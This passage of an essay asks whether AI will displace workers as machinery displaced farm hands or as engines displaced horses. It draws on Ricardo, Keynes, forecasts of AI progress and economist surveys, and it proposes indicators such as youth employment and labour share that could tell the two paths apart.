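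Imas thinks Ricardo was right about which jobs would disappear but failed to see that people would spend their savings on services and so create new jobs. The share of Americans of prime working age who have a job is now close to the record set in 2000. Imas expects this would have surprised Ricardo.

This is a little unfair to Ricardo, who wanted only to prove that machinery can harm workers. He assumed a sudden invention to make the principle clear, but added that in reality "these discoveries are gradual". He also expected higher profits to lead to more saving, which would in time restore the demand for labour. He noted that workers do better when the rich spend on servants rather than on fine furniture, which is close to Imas's argument about human service.

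Ricardo had one other reason for optimism, which may not apply to AI. He thought discouraging machinery would be a mistake, because investors would take their money abroad, whereas machines at home would always create some jobs. He wrote that "machinery cannot be worked without the assistance of men" and that people also had to build it, and both were true of every machine he could have known.

The economist John Maynard Keynes was more optimistic in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), where he described unemployment caused by technology as "a temporary phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a century, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1 per cent a year. He thought a fifteen-hour week might then be enough work to keep people contented.

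Keynes also thought that farming, mining and manufacturing might soon need only a quarter of the human effort they then took, and American farming did go on to make savings on that scale. He forecast the technology correctly but misjudged how people would respond. He expected them to satisfy most of their needs and turn to leisure, although he recognised that the wish to outdo other people might have no limit. Most people chose to keep working and buy more. Project Syndicate's *Economic Possibilities for Our Overworked Grandchildren* calls his prediction about leisure "far off the mark".

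Later warnings about job losses also proved wrong, including Leontief's in the 1980s. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) quotes the description of an old programme about microchips that, with a few words changed, could be about AI. It includes a warning that microchips would "cost millions of jobs" and a question about why nobody was talking about it.

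These failed forecasts are a good reason to doubt anyone who is sure that mass unemployment is near. People can list the jobs a machine will take more easily than they can imagine the ones that will follow. But the forecasts are weaker evidence about whether labour will ever lose its value, because they all concerned machines that left people plenty of other work to do.

### Forecasters have underestimated AI itself

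Recent forecasts of what AI would be able to do have mostly been too low. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, were among those who underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and the error was slight. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

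Some of the misses were very large:

| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test (Todd's own forecast) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd's own forecast) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
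| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem (survey of AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most other forecasters about both tests. The researchers' forecast came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 people. AI beat that forecast by about 28 years in September 2026, when OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow.

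The misses are not fully independent, because AI began to improve faster in 2024 and many forecasters were unsure whether that would last. One-year forecasts have been more accurate. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7 per cent. The one large miss was on a hacking test, where the median forecast was 62 per cent and AI scored 82 per cent.

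However, Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on total output or employment by now. AI revenue has grown faster than almost anyone predicted, but at $100 billion it is equivalent to only about a third of one per cent of American output. Someone who had known in early 2025 how good AI would be in late 2026 might well have predicted far more disruption than has happened.

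### How experts can agree on AI and differ on jobs

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May on artificial general intelligence. The institute defines this as a commercial AI system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks. The system can cost up to five times as much as a person and still meet the definition.

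The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. The median date, assuming this happens, was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Because of that assumption, an expert who held the median view on both questions would give a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) by 2050 and 20 per cent by 2039.

These dates may already be too late. In the same survey, experts and superforecasters expected that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete software tasks that take people about three and a half hours, with 80 per cent success. METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for one model before the survey closed.

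Under this definition, a person could also expect such a system soon without expecting it to replace many workers at once. An AI that costs five times as much as an accountant would not push down accountants' pay, though this might not last long. If the AI's cost fell 13-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has estimated for a given level of performance, it would match the accountant's in about eight months.

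To study this kind of disagreement, Karger and colleagues gave 69 economists three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked how likely each was and what would follow from it. In the "rapid" scenario, AI outperforms people at most cognitive and physical tasks and costs no more than they do. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average, and put the chance of moderate or rapid progress at 61 per cent.

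About 60 per cent of the variation in forecasts of the share of adults in the labour force in 2050 came from each economist's own uncertainty. Another 40 per cent came from disagreement about what would happen within a given scenario, and only 0.2 per cent from disagreement about which scenario was likely. The economists disagreed about how fast firms would adopt AI, how many new jobs would appear and how governments would respond.

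That 0.2 per cent is so small partly because most of these economists expected even rapid progress to have fairly mild effects. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of about 7 per cent or less, and another quarter gave it 20 per cent or more. But their median forecasts for the labour force in the rapid and slow scenarios were only 4.2 points apart, so raising the chance of rapid progress from 7 to 20 per cent, at the expense of slow progress, changes the overall forecast by only about half a point. If they had expected rapid progress to put most people out of work, their differing views about AI would have affected the forecasts far more. Two economists may also have imagined different machines in the rapid scenario, such as better or worse robots, and the calculation counts that as a disagreement about economics.

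### What works better than one analogy?

One alternative is to run the same model under different assumptions, as the growth simulations of Jones and Tonetti do. Forecasters can do something similar by saying what they expect in each of several scenarios. These are the economists' median forecasts for the United States in 2050:

| | Recent figure | Slow AI progress | Overall forecast | Rapid AI progress |
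|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults in the labour force | 62% | 59.2% | 58.3% | 55% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| Unemployment rate | about 4% | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| Median household income, after inflation | $80,610 | $91,864 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

In this table, the rapid-progress scenario looks much more like the shift out of farming than like what happened to horses. The economists' growth forecasts put output in 2050 at $54.7 trillion with rapid progress and $43.7 trillion in the overall forecast. Workers would receive 45 per cent of the first, or about $24.6 trillion, and 50 per cent of the second, or about $21.9 trillion. Total labour income would be 13 per cent higher with rapid progress, even though fewer people would be working and labour's share would be smaller.

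The median forecasts are very uncertain. In the rapid scenario, the economists expected the labour force in 2050 to be between 45.5 and 61 per cent of adults, with a one-in-five chance that the true figure would fall outside that range. AI experts were more pessimistic than the economists about the labour share, which they expected to fall to 40 per cent.

Pooling many people's forecasts usually beats relying on one, because some of their errors cancel out. How much it helps depends on how far they make the same mistakes. If n forecasters are equally good and the correlation between their errors is r, then:

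error of the average / error of one forecaster = √(r + (1 − r)/n)

If 100 forecasters make unrelated errors, the typical error of their average forecast is a tenth of one forecaster's. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is 71 per cent of one forecaster's. Most of the groups that Todd scored made forecasts that were too slow, so their errors were clearly related.

Forecasts about jobs probably share errors too. Many of the economists justified their predictions by pointing to the slow spread of electricity, cars and personal computers, and the survey displayed past data prominently beside each question. Karger and colleagues accept that this may have tied the answers too closely to history. A pooled forecast would then partly restate the historical comparison as a number.

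Groups that pool forecasts in different ways reach different answers. Frazier and Turan (2026), in *Forecasting AI's Impact on the Economy with Deger Turan, CEO of Metaculus*, discuss forecasts from Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. These forecasts point to a possible fall in total American employment by 2035, whereas the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects growth of 3 per cent over the decade. *We need well-capitalized prediction markets for AI impacts* proposes that people bet on such questions, which would reward those who were right. Betting works best on questions that can be settled within a few years, because few people will tie up money until 2050.

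AI can now make forecasts too. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a small margin that could easily be chance. A team of all 274 AI systems did much worse, so adding weak forecasters to a pool can make it less accurate. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that nobody yet knows how well AI handles conditional questions, such as what will happen to wages if AI can do most office work. These questions matter most here, but they are hard to score because nobody learns the answer unless the condition comes true.

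### Which signs would separate the two paths?

Some figures should move differently depending on whether workers are following the path of the farm hands or that of the horses:

| Indicator | Path of the farm hands | Path of the horses |
|---|---|---|
| Pay in jobs that AI cannot do | Rises as customers get richer | Falls as displaced workers crowd in |
| Employment of people aged 22 to 25 | Growth in other work makes up for losses in exposed jobs | Total employment keeps falling |
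| Pay of displaced workers after five years | Recovers, at least for younger ones | Stays well below its old level at every age |
| New kinds of work | Employers hire people to do it for many years | AI does most of it from the start |
| Labour share | Settles, perhaps at a lower level | Keeps falling |
| Human work in the whole supply chain | Every important product still needs a good deal | Some products need almost none |
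| Adults in the labour force | Falls slowly as the population ages | Falls much faster than ageing can explain |

Youth employment is the most worrying indicator so far. In the payroll data, other work has replaced only about two-thirds of the jobs that young people lost in occupations exposed to AI.

Measuring how much of a product's price goes to workers requires counting wages along the whole supply chain, as well as in the final factory. Suppose a $100 computer comes from an automated plant that pays $10 in wages, keeps $30 for its owners and spends $60 on parts. The makers of the parts pay $40 in wages and keep $20. Owners receive three-quarters of the $40 the plant has left after buying parts, but only half of the full $100 price. Trammell told Patel that owners' share of American computers and electronics, measured across the whole supply chain, has been stable at around 50 per cent.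 He expects it eventually to reach 100 per cent for some goods, which has never happened before.

The unemployment rate is missing from the table because it could stay low on either path. It leaves out people who have stopped looking for work, and it counts a programmer who now delivers parcels as employed. A panel surveyed by Indeed Hiring Lab (2026) expects American unemployment of about 4.4 per cent in mid-2027, but that forecast is little help in telling which path workers are on.

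Comparisons between exposed and unexposed jobs also depend on how researchers measure exposure. Fortune (2026) describes five methods that give different results, so a trend that appears with only one of them deserves little trust. Two of the methods use records of what people ask Claude or Microsoft's Copilot to do, one relies on human experts, one on ChatGPT's ratings of its own usefulness, and one on searches of job advertisements for AI skills. Estimates of what AI could do in theory are higher than those based on actual use.

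If AI reduces the value of human labour, pay will probably fall before employment does, since the price of horses collapsed while most farms still used them. But high pay and employment while AI still leaves people a lot to do are only limited evidence that demand for their work will last, because the number of horses also grew for decades as the railways spread.

The most informative cases will be occupations whose workers move into jobs that AI could also learn, because they can help show whether displaced workers always recover or recover only while machines cannot do their new work. Results from farming cannot distinguish between these two theories. Suppose that people who lost office jobs took up new office work and were still earning well ten years later, although AI had become able to do that work too. If this outcome had an 80 per cent chance under the first theory and a 20 per cent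 chance under the second, the odds would shift fourfold towards the first.
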